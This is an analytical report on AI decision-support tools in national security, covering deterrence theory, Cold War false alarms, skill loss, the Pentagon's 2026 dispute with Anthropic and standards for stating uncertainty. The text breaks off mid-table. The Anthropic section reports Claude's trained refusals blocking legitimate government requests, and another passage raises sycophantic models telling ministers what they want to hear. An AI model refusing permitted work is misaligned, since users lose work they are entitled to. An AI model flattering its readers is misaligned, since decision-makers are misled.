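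Schelling concludes that a state can gain by helping its enemy. If a rival fears a surprise attack, the state may benefit from improving the rival's alert system, or from weakening its own ability to achieve surprise in a way the rival can see. He compares the two states to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same logic, a state with very good warning software might be safer if its rival had equally good software.

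### Less time to think

Faster planning also reduces the time a rival has to notice an attack coming. If software cut US air planners' cycle from 72 hours to 24, a rival would have 48 fewer hours to spot and interpret signs of preparation.

Cold War missile warning shows how one side's progress can cancel the other's. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes Soviet efforts to gain more warning time. In the late 1970s, Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles and 5 to 15 minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles. New radars and satellites raised this to about 30 minutes for land-based missiles and a little over 15 for submarine-launched ones.

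NATO then began to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe in late 1983. The Soviets calculated that the missiles cut the warning time for an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources estimated the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, but it was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites in West Germany. Correct information about the missile would have made Soviet leaders feel safer, but they had little reason to accept American assurances about its range.

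The Soviet navy was also reducing its response time. Before 1980, its missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of receiving an order. By some point between 1982 and 1985, they could launch within 20 minutes. This made the submarines less vulnerable to a surprise attack but left less time to discover that an order or a warning was a mistake. AI could give leaders back some of that time by checking reports faster, if they don't use the time saved to act sooner.

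### Can uncertainty keep the peace?

Some uncertainty discourages attack. A government that doesn't know where a rival's submarines are can't be confident of destroying them, so it has to expect retaliation. In the first-strike example, this uncertainty helps keep the cost of striking at 4, and a tool that removes it lowers that cost.

Schelling describes another kind of threat, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state may hesitate to threaten nuclear war over a small dispute, because the threat isn't credible. But it can send troops into a situation that neither side fully controls. Suppose the rival faces a 2% chance of nuclear war if it presses on, and would count that war as a loss of 1,000. Its expected loss is 20, so it should back down if it hopes to gain only 10.

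If the rival had a tool that could predict exactly how far it could go before war broke out, it could go right up to that point, and the shared risk of war would no longer restrain it. No tool can do this reliably, but a state that wrongly believed its tool could might take greater risks. This false confidence would be a danger even if the tool's forecasts were right most of the time.

A state doesn't always benefit from keeping a rival uncertain. Schelling distinguishes uncertainty about whether events will get out of control from uncertainty about whether a government will choose to respond. A rival may treat a threat that depends on the government's choice as a bluff. Automation could remove that choice, and Payne cites experiments in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems seemed to be more credible because people had less control over them. Reducing human control would strengthen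 deterrence as long as the system made no mistakes, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union built an early decision-support system to predict an American nuclear attack. RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", combined a computer model with a worldwide search for warning signs. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements, including military strength, the labour pool and currency reserves. A KGB unit of about 200 people kept the database up to date, and the Politburo, the small group that ruled the country, reportedly received its results monthly.

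The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, have a comfortable margin at 70, and be dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The score measured relative strength, but Soviet leaders wanted to know whether the United States intended to attack. The KGB linked the two by assuming that the Americans might attack if they became strong enough. A bad year for the Soviet economy could therefore push the score closer to a warning of an American attack, even if nothing had changed in Washington.

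The search for warning signs had a different weakness. KGB officers abroad had to report possible signs of war preparations, such as lights on late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said officers sent alarming reports they didn't believe because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters could then read the reports as support for its fears. American agencies may have made this worse. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, some double agents passed on material that could suggest the United States was planning to strike first.

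In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an attack, possibly under cover of an exercise. Many historians have described Able Archer as a narrow escape from nuclear war.

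Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using archives across the former Warsaw Pact, he concludes that RYAN was little more than a research project in November 1983 and that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike during the exercise. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, soon to become Soviet leader, told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

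Miles has better evidence about what Soviet leaders thought than the American board, which interviewed American and British officials. The board admitted that it was unclear how far the model influenced the Politburo, and it found no sign that the model was tied to military plans. RYAN is therefore weak evidence that a computer can bring two countries close to war, but better evidence that already frightened leaders can build their fears into a tool's assumptions and get a number that seems to confirm them.

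The episode also shows how little one side may know about the other's tools. In estimates from May and August 1984, American intelligence analysts confidently concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this confidence unjustified. It recommended giving each explanation a probability and estimating the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the fear was real, and that ignoring a real fear would do 100 units of harm while taking a false one seriously would do 5. The expected harm is 20 from ignoring the fear and 4 from taking it seriously, so the less likely explanation should guide policy.

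During Able Archer, the American officers in charge saw signs of the Soviet alert and did nothing. The board praised their decision but attributed it to instinct. A better detection tool might have shown them more Soviet preparations without showing that the preparations were defensive. If the tool had also recommended matching the alert, as one following a cautious military doctrine might, it could have made both sides less secure.

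### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning computer. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip generated false, changing counts of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no attack.

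In both cases one computer sent the same warning to several headquarters, so their agreement added no evidence, as with the two linked tools in the earlier example. The original sensor data did provide evidence, because the fault had not affected them. A modern system that combines all the sensor feeds into a single assessment could make it harder to check a warning against the original data, unless it also lets officers see each feed separately.

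On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new. Ground radars later detected no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

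These were the same kind of satellites that had given Soviet leaders more warning time. They made the country better informed on average but introduced a new source of error. Petrov judged the report partly by whether the attack it described made sense as a plan, which the satellites could not do. Modern software might be able to, but only if its developers had included that check or the model could apply it without being prompted.

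The danger of such an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If the chance rises to 2% in one week of crisis, an alarm that week has about a 51% chance of being real. In the first-strike example, a government with ordinary targeting would still wait, because its threshold for launching is 57%. A government with excellent targeting has a threshold of 40%, so it would launch its missiles even if a faulty chip had caused the alarm.

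Officers caught all three errors, but they had other evidence to check, or a good reason to doubt the system, and enough time to act on it. With only one combined feed and two minutes, they might have done no better than the machines. The cases therefore don't prove that a human must remain in charge, though they are sometimes cited as proof.

### AI and nuclear decisions today

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review arguments on both sides. Advanced AI might help to monitor arms control agreements and might be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that lead people to misjudge a rival. But it might also overlook things that people grasp intuitively. The paper cites Payne's 2018 argument that a machine programmed to expect rational opponents could have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and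 Soviet officials avoided.

AI also makes military power harder to compare. Inspectors can count aircraft and missiles, but they cannot measure the quality of a rival's software. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states might therefore both believe they would win a war. A secret cyberattack could have the same effect if the victim entered a crisis without knowing that some of its systems were already disabled. Both are new forms of Fearon's problem of private information. A tool might improve each side's estimate of the other's missiles but make the overall balance less certain, because the tool's own quality is hard to judge.

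Analysts disagree most sharply about hidden nuclear forces. Some fear that AI will find submarines and mobile launchers well enough to make a disarming first strike possible. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to defeat even a very advanced system. To disarm a rival with 20 launchers, an attacker would have to find all of them. If a tool has a 95% chance of finding each launcher, and its errors are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is only 36%. At 99%, it is 82%. A small improvement in an already accurate tool therefore greatly raises the chance of finding every launcher, but an attacker would have no safe way to test whether the tool's true figure was 95% or 99%.

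The rival doesn't know the figure either, and has to plan for it being high. It could triple its force to 60 launchers, which would cut the chance of finding them all from 36% to 5% if each launcher has a 95% chance of being found. It could also keep its missiles ready to launch at short notice. Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

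Lora Saalman, an American analyst who reads Chinese military writing, argued in 2018 that Chinese specialists worried less than Americans about false alarms and more about failing to detect a real attack. This makes sense for a country with a smaller nuclear force, which could lose most of its missiles in one surprise attack. Saalman's account is an outsider's and is now eight years old. China has since built many more missiles, so its specialists may now weigh the two risks differently.

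If Chinese planners still have this priority, they would want a warning tool that responds to weak evidence. Suppose they adjusted the tool in the earlier example to detect 99% of preparations instead of 90%, and false alarms rose from 5% of quiet weeks to 20%. Only about 9% of alarms would then be real. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it might respond to an alarm by moving its missiles out of their bases. An American tool that monitors missile movements could classify this defensive step as preparation for an attack. The two tools would then make each country more afraid of the other, even though both were working as designed.

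American and Chinese leaders have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Human control rules out some dangers of automation, but a person can still make the decision based on a tool's mistaken warning.

### Disagreements about fact and about theory

Some of these disputes concern facts. Engineers could in principle find out how many submarines a given tool can track, though navies will keep the answer secret. Historians may learn more about RYAN as archives open. Armed forces could find out from their own exercises whether staff use the time a tool saves for checking or for acting sooner.

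Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. In Fearon's bargaining example, states fight over something they both want, and accurate estimates help them agree on terms. In Schelling's, both states would rather have peace, but peace depends on whether each can be sure the other won't attack. A territorial dispute between two nuclear powers can involve both problems at once. The same tool could make a settlement easier to find and a surprise attack more tempting, and neither theory predicts which effect will be larger.

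Bargaining theory also doesn't imply that accurate information always prevents war. Fearon describes a "commitment problem", in which states can see a deal that both prefer to war but can't trust each other to keep it. Suppose two states are evenly matched today, and a forecasting tool correctly predicts that one of them will have an 80% chance of winning a war in ten years. With the costs in Fearon's example, the declining state can expect 30 from fighting now but nothing from fighting in ten years, so its rival could then take the whole prize. The rival might promise to leave it a fair share, but no court could enforce the promise.

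A government without the tool might expect the balance of power to last, and so keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would attack the other just to stop an AI programme, since both have nuclear weapons and leaders may not believe forecasts of rapid change. A more convincing forecast would reduce that disbelief, and so weaken one of the restraints on an attack.

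## What do the tools do to the institutions that adopt them?

A government that uses a decision-support system can learn more about its rivals and still become less certain about its own institutions. After several years, its leaders may not know how well their staff would cope without the system, who really made a particular decision, or whether the supplier will still provide the software next year. Figures for the system's accuracy don't measure these uncertainties.

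Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time and available for 95% of decisions, and staff working without it are right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy is then about 94%. If lack of practice lowers the staff's own accuracy to 60%, overall accuracy drops only to about 93%, which is still far better than having no tool, so nobody has much reason to notice the loss. But an enemy will try to disable the tool when decisions matter most. If it succeeds, leaders who expect their staff to be right 80% of the time will be relying on people who are right 60% of the time.

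### Staff and skills

An institution can no longer check its tools when the people who could do so leave or those who stay get out of practice. With Maven, 20 people did targeting work that once took 2,000, and they could not do it by hand if the system failed. The Pentagon also cut its civilian-protection staff before the Minab strike, though for political reasons, not because software had replaced them.

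Australia's automated "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed human checks from the process of identifying welfare debts. It used simple rules and no AI. The scheme divided recipients' yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had correctly claimed benefits. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches, but the scheme left recipients to disprove the debts. It wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that it was neither fair nor legal.

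The best direct evidence that people lose skills through disuse comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop. No armed force has published a similar comparison for its analysts or planners.

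Military staff could lose a different kind of skill. Pfaff expects people to stop assembling the picture of a battle and concentrate on interpreting it. But analysts may learn to interpret reports partly by assembling them and noticing which sources disagree. In a 2022 study that drew on 30 interviews with NATO commanders and senior staff officers, Søren Sjøgren found that they rely heavily on judgement and intuition when they plan. If junior officers get less practice, their intuition may be worse when they become commanders. This is a prediction that would take a decade or more to test.

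*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an American official who refuses to see any product that staff haven't run through AI at least once. The official wants to force people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable. But if every office did this, managers would have no unaided work to compare against, and they couldn't tell whether their staff were improving or only the software was.

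Losing a skill is sometimes a reasonable trade-off. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was far more accurate. It resumed the lessons in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The academy could revive the skill because it had kept the textbooks and some people who could teach it. An experienced analyst's judgement would be harder to restore because nobody has written it down.

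### Authority, dissent and responsibility

Whoever sets up a decision-support system makes choices that look technical but affect policy. If engineers in the earlier warning example set the tool to detect 99% of attack preparations instead of 90%, and accepted more false alarms in return, the number of alarms in 1,000 weeks would rise from 67 to 216. Ministers would have to respond to a possible attack about three times as often, perhaps without knowing that anyone had changed a setting. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, who organised a research project at the Australian National University on AI and decisions to go to war, warned in 2024 that such systems could disrupt how organisations make decisions. There is little direct evidence yet of how far authority has shifted in war cabinets or military headquarters.

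The tools could also weaken dissent. An analyst who disagrees with a colleague can ask for reasons and may win the argument, but disputing software that thousands of others use means explaining why all of them are wrong. A language model can also produce a fluent reply to every objection within seconds.

The British Post Office shows how badly an institution can handle complaints about its software. Its accounting system, Horizon, reported false shortfalls at local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in them. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the same problem. Since 1999, English courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and branch managers had little access to such evidence. Horizon was not AI, and the Post Office had financial and legal reasons to deny its faults. A military headquarters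 that has staked its reputation on a system has similar reasons to deny faults.

Intelligence agencies had trouble with dissent long before they used language models, and Sarah Logan, an Australian political scientist, argued in a 2024 article that the models could worsen the known "pathologies" of intelligence analysis. The standard example is the American estimate in 2002 that Iraq possessed banned weapons. A Senate committee found in 2004 that analysts had shared a presumption that the weapons existed and had engaged in "layering", which meant building new judgements on old ones without carrying the doubts forward. If three judgements each have an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%, but analysts who treat the first two as facts will still put it at 80%.

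A language model could speed up this process by rewriting a cautious assessment as a confident sentence in the next day's briefing, which another model summarises the day after. A minister who dislikes an assessment could also get a more welcome one from a sycophantic model without pressuring any analyst. But software could attach the original probability to every later use of a judgement, which staff rarely have time to do. Logan is predicting how agencies will use the models, and no public study has yet compared finished intelligence assessments written with and without them.

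When something goes wrong, it can be hard to say who was responsible. At Minab, three parties could each plausibly blame another: the office that maintained the false record, the analyst who noted the change in a separate tool, and the commanders who reportedly bypassed a warning. Large organisations have always had this problem, but the tools add more people who might be responsible, including suppliers and the engineers who choose the settings.

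American policy has not made these responsibilities much clearer. A presidential memorandum signed in June made assurance, meaning checks that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that the memorandum named no office to do this work and provided no money for it. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) raised concerns about misuse of the tools and about what the Pentagon tells Congress and the public about how it uses them.

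### Many offices, one model

Suppose ten offices each use a tool that misses 10% of warning signs. On average, one office in ten will miss any given sign, whether they use the same model or different ones. If they use ten models whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten offices miss the same sign is one in ten billion. If they all use one model that gives every office the same answer, the chance is one in ten. An official who sees only the average error rate can't tell whether the other offices would be likely to catch a sign that one of them missed.

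In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency services around the world. An update that made a language model slightly worse at reading images would be harder to notice than those crashes, because every office would keep working.

The Pentagon now requires its organisations to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This stops them from falling behind, but many offices may switch to the same untried version in the same month. Using several companies' models should help, though less than it would if the models failed independently. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on easy questions and found that models from different companies can fail on the same question.

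### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon became unsure of a tool for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out mostly undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company had a top-secret clearance, received after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

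In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but insisted that no supplier could have a veto over the department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

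On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for products an adversary might sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The district court observed that this would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

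Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The bombing of Iran began the next day, and Central Command used Claude inside Maven to fight the war. The Pentagon still depended on Anthropic after calling it a danger to national security.

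The Pentagon justified the designation in a memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once it was in use. Any change would require a new model, which the Pentagon would test first. The government did not rebut this evidence, so its engineers could probably have settled the question before the designation.

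By May the government's argument had moved towards Anthropic's future conduct. The government's lawyer spoke in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This concern is more reasonable, because a supplier that can't interfere with an existing model can still withhold the next one, and an old model soon falls behind. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that doesn't trust a supplier can stop buying from it.

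The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, responded that the company was still a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). The Pentagon had also excluded the company under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington was reviewing that exclusion.

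The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies partly on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The opinion also cites a dispute over a military operation abroad that left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". According to the district court, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

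The two rulings concern different laws, and each is right about part of the uncertainty. Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model, but a model can have refusals built in before delivery, and testers will find only those their questions trigger. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, the standard commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A clause permitting "all lawful uses" removes a contractual limit but not a trained refusal. Changing suppliers doesn't remove this uncertainty either, since the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

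On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

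### From one supplier to eight

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use the technology of eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Some reports list seven because Oracle joined later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon presented the variety of suppliers as protection against "lock-in", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Michael later told reporters that, dispute or not, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" because any supplier might fall behind.

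Replacing Claude took longer than planned. In March the Pentagon gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a deadline that passed on 1 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, and that all of Maven's had moved some months earlier. He added that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the move shows that the Pentagon could replace a model at the centre of its main targeting system while fighting a war.

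The eight suppliers provide fewer than eight independent opinions, because several mainly sell computing power or chips and NVIDIA is an investor in Reflection. More suppliers also mean more models to evaluate. If only five of the eight released four models a year each, the Pentagon would have 20 to test instead of four, with 30 days for each. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not expanded its testing facilities, workforce or legal staff to match. The Pentagon is now less likely to lose all its models at once, but its staff may know less about how each one fails.

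### What an intruder could learn

Officials' questions reveal what they are worried about and what they are planning. Suppose a government's staff ask many questions about a foreign port in 90% of the weeks when the government is planning an operation there, and in 1% of other weeks. A rival who saw a burst of these questions, but none of the plans, would raise its estimate of the chance of such an operation from 2% to 65%.

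A rival that can see the questions analysts ask a tool also learns what they don't know. If they keep asking where its fourth submarine is, the rival learns that this submarine is well hidden and that the other three may not be. It could then move those three or send out decoys, and the tool would have reduced the rival's uncertainty more than its owner's.

Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's questions, which gives them some protection if the company is breached, but also means it can't find its model's mistakes unless users report them. This doesn't protect the questions from an intruder in the government's or a contractor's own network. One official told Vincent that Claude could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. Officials who see such a difference will be tempted to enter work questions into their private accounts, where government security teams can't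 protect them.

Putting everything on one platform makes an intrusion less likely but more damaging. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Suppose ten separate systems each hold a tenth of an army's secrets, and each has a 5% chance of a breach in a year. The army will lose 5% of its secrets a year on average, but if the breaches are independent, it is extremely unlikely to lose them all at once. If one well-guarded platform replaces the ten and has a 2% chance of a breach, the average loss falls to 2%, but the army now has a 2% chance each year of losing everything.

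In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, which it had stored in one place. An intruder in a targeting platform could alter records as well as copy them. A false label would then reach everyone who relied on the platform, and staff who no longer kept their own spreadsheets would have nothing to check it against.

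### What institutions gain

Institutions also forget, hide mistakes and lose expertise without AI. If a third of an office's staff move to new posts each year, about 30% of the original group will remain after three years. Those who leave take much of what they know with them. A shared system can keep their notes, sources and reasons for rejecting an option, and a language model can find the relevant page when a newcomer asks. At Minab, a system that connected the analyst's 2019 note to the target database might have saved the school.

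The tools can also make decisions easier to review. When officers decide something in a corridor or by telephone, investigators have to rely on the officers' memories. Software can record which sources were on the screen, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them and how long the decision took. Such a log would make it harder for offices to blame one another and would protect an analyst who had objected and been ignored. But a government can keep the logs secret, as happened with the Minab inquiry, and staff who know that the system records everything may be less willing to voice doubts.

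Institutions that share a system can also learn from mistakes faster. Central Command made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. Shared software spreads errors, but a correction can also reach every user overnight, while retraining thousands of people takes months and some will forget. Institutions learn fastest when a question has a clear answer, such as whether a building was a school. Pfaff notes that a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on false reasoning, so planners could learn the wrong lesson from a log of outcomes.

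Software could even build the skills that critics expect it to erode. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only when their environment is fairly regular and they get plenty of practice with feedback. Most officers see few real crises, but a simulator could let them practice on hundreds and fail safely. But the training would be only as good as the simulated opponents, and language models playing national leaders have so far behaved quite differently from people.

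Small states may have the most to gain. In a foreign ministry with 50 analysts, each analyst has about four countries to follow, and many of the reports are in languages nobody there reads. If each person in a ministry of 200 saved two hours a week, as users of the US State Department's chat tool reportedly do, the ministry would gain the equivalent of ten full-time staff. Its officials could get a first assessment of a distant crisis the same day instead of waiting for an ally's account, and could check that account when it came.

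These states would also be more dependent on their suppliers. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with emergency powers, sign up eight other companies and replace a model within months. A country of five million people can't do any of this, and most leading models come from American or Chinese companies whose governments might restrict access in a crisis. An open-weight model avoids this danger because a ministry can download it and run it on its own computers, where nobody can withdraw it. But the ministry would then have to maintain and test the model itself, which requires the specialists that small states find hardest to recruit.

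## Which practices and rules make the tools' advice more dependable?

Intelligence agencies already have written standards for expressing doubt, describing sources and considering alternatives, and many of these can also apply to software. Most take time or staff to follow, and researchers have tested only a few with the people who would use them in a crisis.

### Words with numbers attached

The 2002 American estimate on Iraqi weapons contained unexplained statements of confidence. According to National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress, in 2004, to require checks on how agencies express uncertainty. A directive followed in 2007. The current version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), ties each range of probability to fixed terms.

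| Probability | Permitted terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely, probable |
| 80–95% | very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, nearly certain |

In the earlier warning example, one alarm means that an attack is "unlikely" (27%), and two independent alarms mean that it is "very likely" (87%). A minister who knows the scale will not confuse the two. But each term covers a wide range of probabilities. The cautious minister in the mobilisation example, who put the harm of mobilising needlessly at five units, should mobilise once the probability passes 33%. "Unlikely" includes probabilities both above and below 33%, so this minister needs the number.

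The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, and forbids analysts to state both in one sentence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who has read one report from an untested source might put the chance of an attack at 50% with low confidence. Operators could read a "90%" on a targeting screen as either likelihood or confidence, and designers would remove some confusion by labelling which it is.

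Analysts do not always follow the scale. In an article for The Cipher Brief, an editor of intelligence assessments calls it restrictive and cumbersome, and argues that the best work is often an email or a phone call. The editor thinks analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the standards, which the editor defines as less than 30% of the time. Readers would have had to guess what the phrase meant without that figure, which somewhat supports the directive. Software can remove much of the labour by automatically attaching the approved term and number to every judgement, but making sure the number is justified is harder.

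### One rating for a minister

Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, and a separate rating for analysts' confidence. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to fit AI into this system. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the work from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI research.

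One proposal is to reduce the technical detail in steps. An analyst starts with several details about a model, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data, and condenses them into two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency. The analyst then merges those into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which influences the final wording that the minister reads.

Merging the two measures into one rating is sensible because ministers have little time, but it hides a difference that can matter. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time every month, while another is right 98% of the time in most months and 60% in a few. They could receive the same rating, although only the second is likely to fail badly in a particular crisis. Hughes and colleagues partly address this by keeping the detail available on request and recommending short expert briefings before the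 most serious decisions, but a minister would still have to know when to ask for the detail.

The researchers also ran an exercise on election security with 16 senior British officials, using invented outputs from a plausible AI classifier. The officials scrutinised these outputs more than they normally scrutinise other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and were willing to start an investigation because of its output, but not to take high-stakes action based on that output alone. The evidence on the tools suggests that officials should behave roughly this way. However, they knew that researchers were watching, and the exercise dates from January 2024. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less reassurance as AI becomes familiar, which would be a mistake unless the tools also became more reliable.

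### Do uncertainty displays help?

A few researchers have tested the effect of showing uncertainty on military displays. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) describes an experiment with a simulated battle on a tactical map, where software had identified the targets. One version of the map showed the probability of each identification on a label that was always visible, while another showed it only when users moved the cursor over a dot. The researchers paused the battle at decision points and tested how well users understood the situation. Users understood it best with the labels.

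The experiment had few participants and compared only two designs. It also provides better evidence about awareness than about decisions, because an officer may know that an identification is only 60% certain and still order the strike. Outside the military, Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 analysis that showing people the AI's confidence had no significant benefit.

Displaying a tool's confidence can help only if the numbers are roughly right. If a tool reports 90% and that figure is too high, showing it clearly would mislead an attentive officer more than hiding it would. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report for a US national laboratory, treats the goal as calibrated trust, or relying on a tool as much as its performance warrants.

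### The age and origin of each record

Under Directive 203, analysts should describe how old their information is and whether it is still current. Map software could do the same for every icon. In the earlier example, one in ten of the remaining vehicles moves away each day, so a vehicle seen three days ago has about a 73% chance of still being there. The software could print that figure or fade the icon.

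A date alone is less useful, because some records go out of date faster than others. On the figures used earlier, a ten-year-old record of a building is about 99% likely to be right, while a day-old record of a vehicle is only 90% likely to be. A rule that flagged every record older than a year would flag nearly all the building records and none of the vehicle records. But the errors differ in the harm they can cause. An outdated building record can lead to an attack on a school, whereas a missile aimed at a truck that has left may hit an empty field. A good display would therefore reflect both the chance of error and the harm that could result.

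Showing where each record came from lets an analyst see when two reports share an origin and avoid mistaking them for independent confirmation. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines* describes new American standards for how agencies should cite public and commercial data in their reports. For AI advice, the record should also include the model version. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how a judgement has changed from earlier ones, and they can't do this without knowing whether new evidence or a new model caused the change.

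The main expense is adding dates and origins to records in old databases that never had them. A correction in one system also may not reach another, as the Minab case showed.

### Ten forecasts and a score

Suppose a tool made these ten forecasts last month. The last column gives each forecast's squared error, which the Brier score averages.

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
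| The supply convoy arrives by Friday | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The rival extends its naval exercise | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| The port reopens | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The local ceasefire lasts all week | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| The rival's bombers return to base | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The rival's parliament approves a call-up | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Talks resume | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
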